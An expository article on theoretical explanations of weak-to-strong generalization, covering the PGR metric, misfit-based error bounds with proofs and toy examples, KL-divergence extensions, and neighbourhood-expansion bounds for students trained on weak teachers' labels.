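# Theoretical explanations of strong students outperforming weak supervisors

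## Why it is surprising that a student can beat its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a machine-learning model to become more accurate than the weaker model whose answers it was trained on. The weaker model, called the teacher, labels a set of examples. It might mark film reviews as favourable or hostile, and get some of them wrong. The stronger model, called the student, trains on these weak labels and never sees the correct ones. Researchers then score both models against the correct labels. The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's, and it is positive in many experiments.

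Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the name and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were worried that people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a version of that situation now by having a small model supervise a large one. It is also statistically puzzling that the student can outperform its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and a student that trained perfectly would be exactly as bad as its teacher.

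### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues took three models pretrained on a broad body of text and fine-tuned them by training them further on a narrower set of labelled examples. The teacher was a small model trained on correct labels. It then labelled a new set of examples, and the student, a large model, trained on those labels. A second copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Its score serves as a ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with good supervision.

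The three scores combine into one measure, the performance gap recovered, usually shortened to PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1.

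The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers but over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people preferred, students usually recovered about 10 per cent. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they differed from the weak label. This raised the median recovery for the smallest teacher and largest student from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

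EleutherAI, an open-source research group, has since repeated the basic experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left a gap to recover. Later work has mostly tried to improve on plain training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best of these methods also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system.

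PGR loses its meaning when the teacher and the ceiling score almost alike, because its denominator is then close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one value of 1,537.5 per cent. PGR also includes whatever the student could already do before it saw any weak labels. Scores in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how much this matters. On general-knowledge questions, the teacher, a model of one billion parameters, scored 43.1 per cent. A student of 13 billion parameters scored 73.8 per cent before any fine-tuning, 74.7 after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2 after training on correct ones. The student's PGR was 83 per cent after training on the weak labels, but it was already 81 per cent before training. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery from the student's own starting score, which gives 12 per cent.

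Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should copy its teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero, provided it can compute the teacher's function. They saw signs of such imitation in reward-modelling runs with large gaps between student and teacher, where the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. But larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to match those mistakes and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

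### What a student can represent, and what it prefers

To illustrate these terms, suppose there are only four film reviews, all equally common, and the correct score is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. The teacher counts words of praise, which works except on a sarcastic review, because it is hostile but full of praise.

| Review | Correct score | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
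| Warm praise | +1 | +1 | +½ |
| Plain praise | +1 | +1 | +½ |
| Plain complaint | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| Sarcastic complaint | −1 | +1 | −½ |

The student first turns each review into numbers, called the review's representation. A simpler function, the output head, then turns those numbers into a prediction. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) describe models this way in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. Here the representation is a single number, the reviewer's overall verdict, equal to +1 or −1, and the head multiplies it by a weight w. Training on the weak labels can only change w. Setting w = ½ minimizes the squared error against the teacher's four labels and gives the last column. The student's mean squared error against the correct scores is 0.25, and the teacher's is 1. If the sign counts as the answer, the student gets all four reviews right and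 the teacher gets three.

The student's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can learn to compute, one for each value of w. The class includes the correct scoring rule, at w = 1, a property called realizability. Because the class excludes the teacher's rule, this student cannot copy the teacher's mistake about sarcasm, however long it trains.

Realizability alone does not guarantee that the student beats its teacher. If the student also receives the teacher's count of praising words, its hypothesis class contains both the correct rule and the teacher's rule, and a head trained to the end puts all its weight on the word count and reproduces the teacher exactly. Earlier in training, the student's output depends on the scale of the two numbers. If the verdict is three times as large as the word count in the representation, the first step of gradient descent (the usual training method,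 which changes the weights in small steps) from zero weights makes the output proportional to 4.5 times the verdict plus the word count. That sum is negative for the sarcastic review, which is correct. The student is therefore right early in training and wrong at the end. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy in some of their large models.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on some functions sooner or more readily than on others that fit its labels equally well. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's rule of thumb than for the truth, because the rule of thumb predicts them perfectly. The student can still end up closer to the truth if its initial prior on the truth is high enough. In the toy case, the prior is the large scale of the verdict.

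### The error identity

A short calculation shows what any gain requires. Let f be the target concept, meaning the true labelling function, g the teacher and s the trained student. For two functions h and k, let ⟨h, k⟩ stand for the average of h(x)k(x) over all inputs x, and ‖h‖² for ⟨h, h⟩. The teacher's mean squared error is then ‖g − f‖² and the student's is ‖s − f‖². The quantity ‖s − g‖², which measures how far the student still disagrees with its teacher after training, is the misfit. Since s − f equals (s − g) − (f − g), expanding the square gives

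‖s − f‖² = ‖g − f‖² + ‖s − g‖² − 2⟨s − g, f − g⟩

The student's error equals the teacher's error plus the misfit, minus twice the inner product of the student's departure from the teacher and the correction the teacher needed. In the toy case, the teacher needs correcting only on the sarcastic review, by −2, and the student departs from it there by −1.5. The product is 3, or 0.75 averaged over the four reviews. The misfit is also 0.75, so the student's error is 1 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0.25. (The gain equals the misfit here, as the Pythagorean theorem ensures for a linear hypothesis class that contains the target.) The calculation doesn't depend on how the student was trained. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a more general identity of the same form, which covers the relative entropy behind the standard training loss for classifiers.

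The student wins only if twice the inner product exceeds the misfit. In geometrical terms, let θ be the angle between the student's departure and the needed correction. The condition becomes

cos θ > ‖s − g‖ / (2‖f − g‖)

A small departure from the teacher therefore needs to point only slightly towards the truth to reduce the error, while a departure more than twice as long as the needed correction increases the error in every direction. If the angle θ between the departure and the needed correction is below 90 degrees, a departure of the best length removes a share cos² θ of the teacher's error, which is a quarter at 60 degrees.

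With yes-or-no labels, the same condition means that the student must be right in more than half of its disagreements with the teacher, since exactly one of them is right each time. Suppose the teacher is 70 per cent accurate and the student disagrees with it on a fifth of the examples. If the student is right in three quarters of those cases, its accuracy is 80 per cent. If its disagreements are random, it is right in only 30 per cent of them, and its accuracy falls to 62 per cent.

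### The argument from ignorance

Nothing in the weak labels tells the student where they are wrong. Suppose that, once the teacher's labels are known, the target is equally likely to lie in any direction from g. Every possible correction f − g is then as likely as its opposite. The student's departure s − g cannot depend on which of the two is real, because the student has seen only g and the inputs. The inner product averages to zero, and what remains is

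expected student error = expected teacher error + misfit

If a student departs from its teacher in a random direction, its error exceeds the teacher's on average by exactly the misfit between them, so the best policy is to copy the teacher. Even a lucky departure helps little when there are many inputs. Over 10,000 inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the needed correction. With the right sign and the best step length, it still removes only about a ten-thousandth of the teacher's error.

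Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result about what unlabelled data can reveal. In the notation above they split the gain into two parts:

gain = (‖g‖² − ‖s‖²) − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

Anyone with the two models and unlabelled inputs can compute the bracket, but computing the last term also requires the target. In their example, each input consists of three fair coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher outputs 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The student's error is larger than the teacher's by 1 if the target is ½u + v, but smaller by 3 if the target is −½u − v. The teacher, the student and the misfit are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

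The two gains average to +1, not the −1 expected from the misfit of 1, because the two targets are mirror images around zero and not around the teacher. If every target were as likely as its negative whatever the teacher's labels were, those labels would carry no information, and a student that answered zero to everything would beat any teacher on average. The argument from ignorance instead assumes that the teacher's labels are the best available guess.

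A student can beat a teacher that mislabels reviews at random, because averaging over similar reviews cancels many of the errors. This works only if reviews that the student treats as similar usually deserve the same label, which is already a substantial fact about the target. Weak models' mistakes are also not much like random errors. Burns and colleagues stress that these mistakes depend on the content of the example, as with the sarcastic review, which makes them much harder to remove than uniform noise.

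### Inductive bias without pretraining

A student that reliably beats its teacher must therefore match the target in some way that did not come from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues attributed this match to pretraining. They suggested that a large pretrained model should already have good representations of many tasks, so the teacher only has to draw out what the student knows. Later accounts attribute the match to other sources, such as the way similar inputs cluster or a training procedure that does not pass on the teacher's errors. The accounts differ in what they assume the student already represents about the target concept, and in whether something other than pretraining could supply that representation.

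The second question is easy to overlook because a suitable inductive bias and pretraining often occur together. In the toy case, the student needed a number representing the reviewer's verdict, preferably on a large scale. Reading millions of reviews might have produced that number, but a programmer could also have built it in by hand. For simpler targets, the architecture or the training rule may provide a suitable bias. Pretraining also does not guarantee a bias that suits the task, since the students that recovered only a tenth of the gap in reward modelling were pretrained too.

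Researchers disagree about how much pretraining matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call it the essential prerequisite, but they limit this claim to large language models and grant that gains can arise without it in certain models. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in linear regression a student with no pretraining can still outperform a teacher with the same hypothesis class and training rule, if the number of weak labels is in the right range. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with a random, fixed first layer, where the student's only advantage is its greater width. For one family of smooth targets, they find that the student's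 error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so when the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to about a hundredth.

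## Error bounds based on the student's disagreement with its teacher

According to the error identity, a student has lower error than its teacher when its departure from the teacher points far enough towards the truth. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the student's error is always lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit between them.

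As in the film-review example, the student trains only an output head on a fixed representation, minimizing the squared error against the weak labels. The first condition is that the student's hypothesis class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it. Linear heads satisfy this because averaging the weights of two heads averages their outputs. The second condition is realizability, meaning that the class contains the target function. The teacher can be any function.

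As before, let f be the target, g the teacher and s the trained student, and let V be the student's hypothesis class. If V is convex and contains f, and s is the function in V closest to g, then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

### The proof

Training projects the teacher g onto the student's hypothesis class V by finding the point in V nearest to g. The proof shows that the triangle with corners g, s and f has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s, then applies a version of the Pythagorean theorem.

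Start at s and move a small fraction t of the way towards f, to the point s + t(f − s). This point is a weighted average of s and f, so it lies in V by convexity. Since s is already the nearest point of V to g, the new point cannot be nearer:

‖s + t(f − s) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖²

Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖s − g‖² and dividing by t gives

2⟨s − g, f − s⟩ + t‖f − s‖² ≥ 0

This holds however small t is, so ⟨s − g, f − s⟩ cannot be negative. Now write f − g as (f − s) + (s − g) and expand its square:

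‖f − g‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩

The last term is at least zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives the theorem.

With linear heads, the student can also move directly away from f without leaving V, so the inner product must be exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit. If a convex class has an edge, the gain can be larger than the misfit.

The proof requires the student to have a suitable representation, but it doesn't depend on how the student got it or on the size of either model. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a strong model could get such a representation from abundant pretraining data, which is a reason to expect realizability in practice but isn't part of the proof.

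### An example with three inputs

Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, with correct outputs 1, 2 and 3. The teacher answers 2 every time, so its mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The student's error depends on which functions it can compute.

| Student's hypothesis class | Trained student | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of (1, 2, 3) | (6/7, 12/7, 18/7) | 4/7 | 2/21 | 4/7 |
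| All functions | (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Multiples of (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 14/3 | −4 |

The first student can rescale the correct answers but cannot answer 2 every time. The multiple that best fits the teacher is 6/7, which removes six sevenths of the teacher's error. The second student can represent both the target and the teacher, so training makes it copy the teacher. The third can represent neither. It can only answer with multiples of (1, −1, 0), and the multiple with the smallest squared difference from (2, 2, 2) is zero, so it answers zero to everything.

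The class must therefore contain the truth and exclude the teacher's errors. When a linear class contains the target, the teacher's error splits exactly into the part the class can represent, which the student inherits, and the rest, which is the misfit. Suppose the first student could also choose its middle answer freely, so that its class consisted of all outputs of the form (a, b, 3a). It would learn (0.8, 2, 2.4), and its error would rise from 0.095 to 0.133. The larger class still contains the truth, but it can also represent more of the teacher's error.

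A large misfit does not by itself guarantee a small error. The third student's misfit is seven times the first student's, and its error is 49 times as large. The theorem cannot apply to the third student, because it would require a squared error of at most 2/3 − 4, which is negative.

### When the student cannot represent the target exactly

Real models rarely satisfy realizability exactly, so Charikar and colleagues proved a second theorem with some slack. Let ε be the smallest error that any function in the student's class achieves on the correct labels. With unlimited weak labels, their proof gives

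student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2ε + 2√(ε × teacher's error) + 2√(εa)

where a is the mean squared difference between the trained student and the best function in its class. If the student instead trains on n weak labels and all outputs are bounded, the bound gains further terms that shrink in proportion to the fourth root of n. Halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels.

The square roots make the bound sensitive to small failures of realizability. If ε is only 1 per cent of the teacher's error, 2ε adds 2 per cent of that error to the bound, but 2√(ε × teacher's error) adds another 20 per cent. Without the second and third extra terms, the theorem then guarantees a gain only if the misfit exceeds 22 per cent of the teacher's error. Including the last term raises this threshold somewhat.

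For linear heads there is an exact formula, which Li and Cai derive as a special case of a result on combining several teachers. Let r be the size of the part of the teacher's error that the student's class cannot represent, measured as a mean square. Then

gain = r − ε

The student gains whenever it filters out more of the teacher's error than it misses of the target. In the third row of the table, r is 1/2 and ε is 9/2, so the gain is −4. The misfit combines the two quantities because it measures everything in the teacher's labels that the student cannot represent, whether error or truth.

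### Experiments on gain and misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They built a true representation from a random five-layer network that turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and defined each task as a linear function of those features. The teacher's representation came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer one. They pretrained both networks on ten tasks with 2,000 correctly labelled examples each. For each of 100 new tasks, they then trained a linear head for the teacher on correct labels and one for the student on the teacher's labels, again with 2,000 examples. The gain on each task was almost equal to the misfit.

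They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of student. One received the true representation, and the other received it with a little random noise added to every weight, while the teacher received a version with five times as much noise. Gain and misfit again nearly matched. The result for the student with the true representation adds little evidence, since gain and misfit must be equal when the heads are linear and the target is realizable. The other two cases are more informative because they show that the extra terms in the second theorem can be small in practice.

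The researchers also swapped the models, so that an eight-layer teacher supervised a two-layer student. The points now formed a mirror image of the original plot, with each student worse than its teacher by about the misfit. This is expected when the teacher is nearly perfect, because its labels are almost correct and the student's disagreement with them is roughly the student's own error.

The same reversal appeared without swapping the networks when the researchers pretrained both on much less data, five tasks with 250 examples each. The eight-layer student now did worse than its two-layer teacher. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the simpler network learning a better representation from so few examples. They conclude that whether a model counts as strong should depend on the quality of its representation as well as its expressive power, and by that standard the two-layer network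 was the strong model here.

For a test on real data, Charikar and colleagues predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, on three datasets. The student's representation came from MolBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The teachers had two layers, with widths from 8 to 96, and were pretrained for only two epochs. Charikar and colleagues report that the misfit accurately characterized the gain on all three datasets. Similar patterns appeared when models graded essays by learners of English and scored French reviews of public services.

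Their detailed figures for the molecules are less favourable. On the lipophilicity dataset, Lipop, the student with the best teacher had an error of 1.07, while the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, so the misfit overstated the gain by 0.17. On the solubility dataset, ESOL, the corresponding figures were 1.39 and −0.89, so the misfit overstated the gain by 2.28, more than the student's error itself. Charikar and colleagues point out that negative values like −0.89 mean the extra terms are not negligible.

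### Choosing among teachers

If several teachers are available, the theorem suggests choosing the student with the smallest value of its teacher's error minus the misfit. Charikar and colleagues tried this rule with eight teachers on each molecular dataset.

| Dataset | Width of the chosen teacher | Teacher's error minus misfit | Chosen student's error | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
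| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on Lipop and ESOL, but not on FreeSolv. Always choosing the widest teacher would have done equally well on Lipop and ESOL and slightly better on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78 there. This is weak support for the rule, although the FreeSolv results varied a lot between the three ways of splitting the data.

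The rule also requires some correct labels to estimate the teacher's error. Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels, but choosing the teacher with the largest misfit can be a serious mistake even when realizability holds. An example is the earlier student that can compute only multiples of (1, 2, 3), now with a choice of three teachers.

| Teacher's labels | Teacher's error | Misfit | Trained student | Student's error |
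|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.57 | (0.86, 1.71, 2.57) | 0.10 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 3.33 | 3.33 | (1, 2, 3) | 0 |
| (5, 4, 5) | 8 | 3.33 | (2, 4, 6) | 4.67 |

The second teacher has five times the error of the first, yet its student is perfect because the student cannot represent any of that error. The third teacher has the same misfit as the second and produces the same gain, but its error is so large that its student is the worst of the three. Choosing the teacher with the lowest error or the largest misfit therefore does not reliably produce the best student.

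Li and Cai prove that this problem is general for linear students. For students s₁ and s₂ of two different teachers, the difference between their errors is

‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

As with the gain, only the last term requires the target, and only through a single number. One can estimate this number from a modest set of correct labels by multiplying each label by the difference between the two students' outputs and averaging the products. In simulations with artificial teachers, Li and Cai compared the ranking of teachers by accuracy with the ranking by the quality of their students. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the teachers' errors were spread evenly over all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They leave open how often such structure occurs among real models.

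### Classification and the direction of the loss

The original theorem covers squared error, which suits numerical scores. Classifiers usually output probabilities, and developers train them with cross-entropy. When the labels are fixed, minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the relative entropy, or KL divergence. For two probabilities p and q of the answer yes, this is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

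It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, but KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family that includes both the squared error and the KL divergence. Each member of the family comes from a strictly convex function ψ, one whose graph always curves upwards. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of the graph at x above the tangent drawn at y:

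D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Taking ψ(x) = x² gives (x − y)², and taking ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the KL divergence. The Pythagorean argument works for the whole family. If the class is convex and contains f, and s minimizes the average of D(s, g), then on average

D(f, s) ≤ D(f, g) − D(s, g)

The theorem requires training to minimize the reverse KL divergence, KL(s‖g), where the student comes first. Standard cross-entropy training instead minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(g‖s).

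For example, suppose two reviews are equally common, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being favourable. The student cannot tell the reviews apart, so it must give both the same probability. Forward training averages the teacher's probabilities to get 0.7, while reverse training averages their log-odds to get 0.75. Suppose also that the true probability is the same for both reviews, either 0.9 or 0.5.

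| Training loss | Student's answer | Misfit | Gain if the truth is 0.9 | Gain if the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.068 | 0.168 |
| Reverse KL | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With the reverse loss, the gain equals the misfit whichever truth holds. With the forward loss, the gain can be smaller or larger than the misfit, and in the last column it is larger than with the reverse loss. If the class is convex and contains the target f, the gain from forward training still cannot be negative. At the minimum of the forward loss, a small step towards f cannot reduce the loss, so the average over inputs of f × g/s, summed over the possible answers, is at most 1. The result then follows from Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average. The reverse loss also gives a guarantee about the size of the gain.

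Convexity is harder to satisfy for classifiers. A standard classification head passes a linear score through a nonlinear function to get a probability, and the average of two such heads is usually not another such head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k heads. If the target is realizable and the heads' probabilities stay far enough from 0 and 1, the inequality holds with an extra term on the order of 1/√k. With c classes instead of two, the extra term is on the order of √(c/k).

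Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with 100 heads on four language datasets, where GPT-2 supervised larger models of the same family, and on two image datasets, where AlexNet supervised two newer networks. On all four language datasets, the student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of this to the failure of realizability, since the students still had a substantial loss after training on correct labels. Misfit and gain matched much better when they scored both models against the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, instead of against the labels themselves. This supports their explanation, but the test replaced the original task with one that the student could represent by construction.

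*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the same inequality for the reverse KL divergence. It builds on *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which applied the projection argument to a similar loss for regression. Without realizability, the reverse KL bound has an extra term of order √ε, as for squared error, but its sampling terms shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes four times as many labels rather than 16 times as many.

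They also derived a limit on the gain that needs neither convexity nor realizability. For either direction of the divergence, the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. The constant is √2 divided by the smallest probability the models can output. In their experiments that probability was 0.001, which makes the constant about 1,414. The teacher's KL error cannot exceed about 6.9 in that case, so the limit adds information only when the misfit is below about 0.00002.

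Yao and colleagues compared the losses on 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, using models from the GPT-2 family and two datasets of human preferences, one about harmlessness and the other about helpfulness. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12. With the reverse losses, the student matched or beat its teacher in ten. It did worse in the other two, which is possible because the theorem's assumptions need not hold for real language models.

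Later results were more mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared reverse cross-entropy with the standard loss on the same two kinds of data, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. The reverse loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs of models on helpfulness, but for only one of six on harmlessness. The reverse loss was much more robust when they pushed the teacher's probabilities towards one half, because it still provided a useful training signal. The best results came from combining the two losses, for instance by using the reverse loss only where the teacher was unsure.

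### Averaging over many possible teachers

Xu and colleagues also proved a version of the misfit bound that assumes neither convexity nor realizability. Instead of one fixed teacher, they consider what happens on average when the whole experiment is repeated with new training data. Different teachers could then lead to the same trained student. Let m be the average of all the teachers that could have led to the student s, each weighted by its probability. Xu and colleagues call m the posterior mean teacher. For squared error they show that, on average over repetitions,

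student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × ‖s − m‖²)

If the student equals m, the last term is zero and the average gain is exactly the average misfit. This follows from the usual decomposition of error into bias and variance. For a given student, the teachers' average error is the error of their mean plus their spread around it. A student that equals the mean has only the error of the mean, whatever the target is.

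However, the new condition limits what the student can correct. If the student always equals the average of the teachers that could have led to it, then its average answer to each input equals the teachers' average answer. Mistakes that vary between teachers can cancel, but a mistake that all the teachers share remains. If every teacher counts words of praise, averaging them does not correct their mistake on the sarcastic review. In the original theorem, a student could correct such a mistake because its class contained the truth and excluded the error.

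Xu and colleagues show that a student can approach this condition when the teacher is linear and the student is a wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. The student's output weights are trained by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The teacher's d weights vary randomly with variance B, and the student is trained on n weak labels, where n is smaller than d. As the student becomes much wider than the teacher, the misfit approaches B(1 − n/d) and the last term in the bound approaches zero. The gain therefore approaches B/2 when n is half of d.

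This student has no pretraining, but the example is special because Xu and colleagues keep the length of the teachers' average weight vector bounded while the number of weights grows. The average teacher's output therefore shrinks towards zero, and the weak labels are almost entirely random variation. The student gains because it is trained on too few labels to reproduce all of that variation. A student that outputs zero for every input would gain B, which is more than this student gains.

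The experiments by Xu and colleagues also suggest that shared mistakes matter more than variation between teachers. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on separate parts of the data and averaged the copies' predictions to produce the weak labels. This lowered the students' loss, mainly by reducing its variance. But the bias was much larger than the variance, and larger students improved mainly by reducing the bias. Their theorem does not explain that improvement, and they write that existing theory lacks a quantitative account of how pretraining shapes representations and inductive biases.

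### What an untrained representation would change

Charikar and colleagues did not test a student whose representation was random and unrelated to the task. The formula for linear heads, gain = r − ε, makes it possible to work out what would happen in a simple case. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, and the student's k features are random directions in the space of all functions on those inputs, with no preference for any direction. The student can then represent, on average, a share k/N of any given function. The rest of the target becomes ε, and the same share of the teacher's error becomes r. The expected gain is therefore

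(1 − k/N) × (‖g − f‖² − ‖f‖²)

The second bracket compares the teacher's error with the error of predicting zero on every input. If the teacher's error is smaller, the expected gain is negative. In the example with three inputs and the teacher (2, 2, 2), a student with one random feature has an expected gain of −8/3 and an expected misfit of 8/3.

Adding random features reduces ε, but it reduces the misfit at the same rate. Once there are as many features as inputs, the student can represent both the target and the teacher perfectly, so it copies the teacher. With fewer features, the expected gain is still never positive if the teacher beats the zero answer. This is because random features can express the teacher's errors as easily as the target. A useful representation has to make the target easier to express than the errors.

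Such a representation can come from pretraining, but the theorem does not require pretraining. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of a few measurements and the teacher's mistakes are not, the theorem applies to a student restricted to linear functions of those measurements, even if its representation was never trained.

Real untrained networks also differ from the features in this calculation because their architecture makes some functions much easier to represent than others. If the target is one of the easy ones, the student can have a small ε and still avoid much of the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette find gains of this general kind in wide networks with random first layers.

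The misfit theorems explain less when the student trains all its weights, as in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues. The representation then changes during training, and the hypothesis class is generally not convex. If the class contains the teacher, any gain must come before the student fits the weak labels completely, and a theorem about the closest function in the class does not describe the path training takes to it.

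## Error bounds based on similar examples receiving similar labels

Another family of bounds depends on how the examples relate to one another, whereas the misfit theorems depend on which functions the student can represent. If the teacher mislabels a review that resembles many reviews it labels correctly, a student that treats similar reviews alike will tend to label that review correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) derives error bounds from this idea.

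The teacher may decline to label some examples. The examples it labels are called covered, and the rest are uncovered. The student can improve on the teacher in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on covered examples that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, the student is accurate on uncovered examples, even though it never trained on them.

### A teacher that knows two words

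Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, half of them favourable and half hostile. Their teacher labels a review favourable if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and hostile if "horrible" occurs more often. It gives no label if the counts are equal, so it labels only 6 per cent of the reviews. Some of those labels are wrong, for example on a hostile review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden".

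The experiment compared a bag-of-words student with a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The bag-of-words student gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, ignoring their order. The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly, averaged over five training runs for the SentenceBERT student.

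| Model | Covered, hostile | Covered, favourable | Uncovered, hostile | Uncovered, favourable | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5 | 67.1 | no label | no label | – |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100 | 0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student can fit the weak labels perfectly with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It scored the same as its teacher on covered reviews and classified every uncovered review as hostile. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9 per cent when trained on correct labels, not far below the 89.4 per cent of the SentenceBERT classifier, so the hypothesis class was not the obstacle. As in the earlier toy case with the word count, the class contains both the teacher's rule and a good classifier.

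### Why models of random label noise do not fit

Statisticians who study learning from noisy labels often assume that each label is flipped at random, with a probability that depends only on the correct class. A student can average out many such errors, but the two-word teacher's errors are not random. It always gives a particular review the same label, so its chance of mislabelling that review is either 0 or 1.

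The uncovered reviews cause another difficulty. When training data differ from the data of interest, statisticians often give more weight to the training examples most typical of the data of interest. This cannot work here, because the covered and uncovered reviews do not overlap.

Lang and colleagues show that an earlier bound for rule-based teachers explains neither kind of gain. In a simplified version of the film-review example, where the teacher has the same error rate α on both classes, the bound on the student's error is 4α(1 − α) for covered reviews. If the teacher is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the bound is 64 per cent, more than three times the teacher's error. For uncovered reviews the bound is 100 per cent, although random guessing is wrong only half the time.

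### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

In the new bounds, each example has a neighbourhood, the set of examples that count as similar to it. These could be paraphrases of a review, or inputs whose features lie within a fixed distance. Similarity must be symmetric, so if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first. A student is robust at an example if it gives every neighbour the same label as the example.

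Expansion measures how well two groups of examples are connected. Let A and B be two groups, let U be a part of B, and let N(U) be all the neighbours of the examples in U. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every U that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U. Suppose A is the mislabelled hostile reviews, B is the correctly labelled ones, c is 0.8 and q is 0. Then for any half of the correctly labelled reviews, more than 40 per cent of the mislabelled ones must have a neighbour in that half. The theorems require this only for sets that the student could produce, such as the correctly labelled reviews that some function in its hypothesis class gets right.

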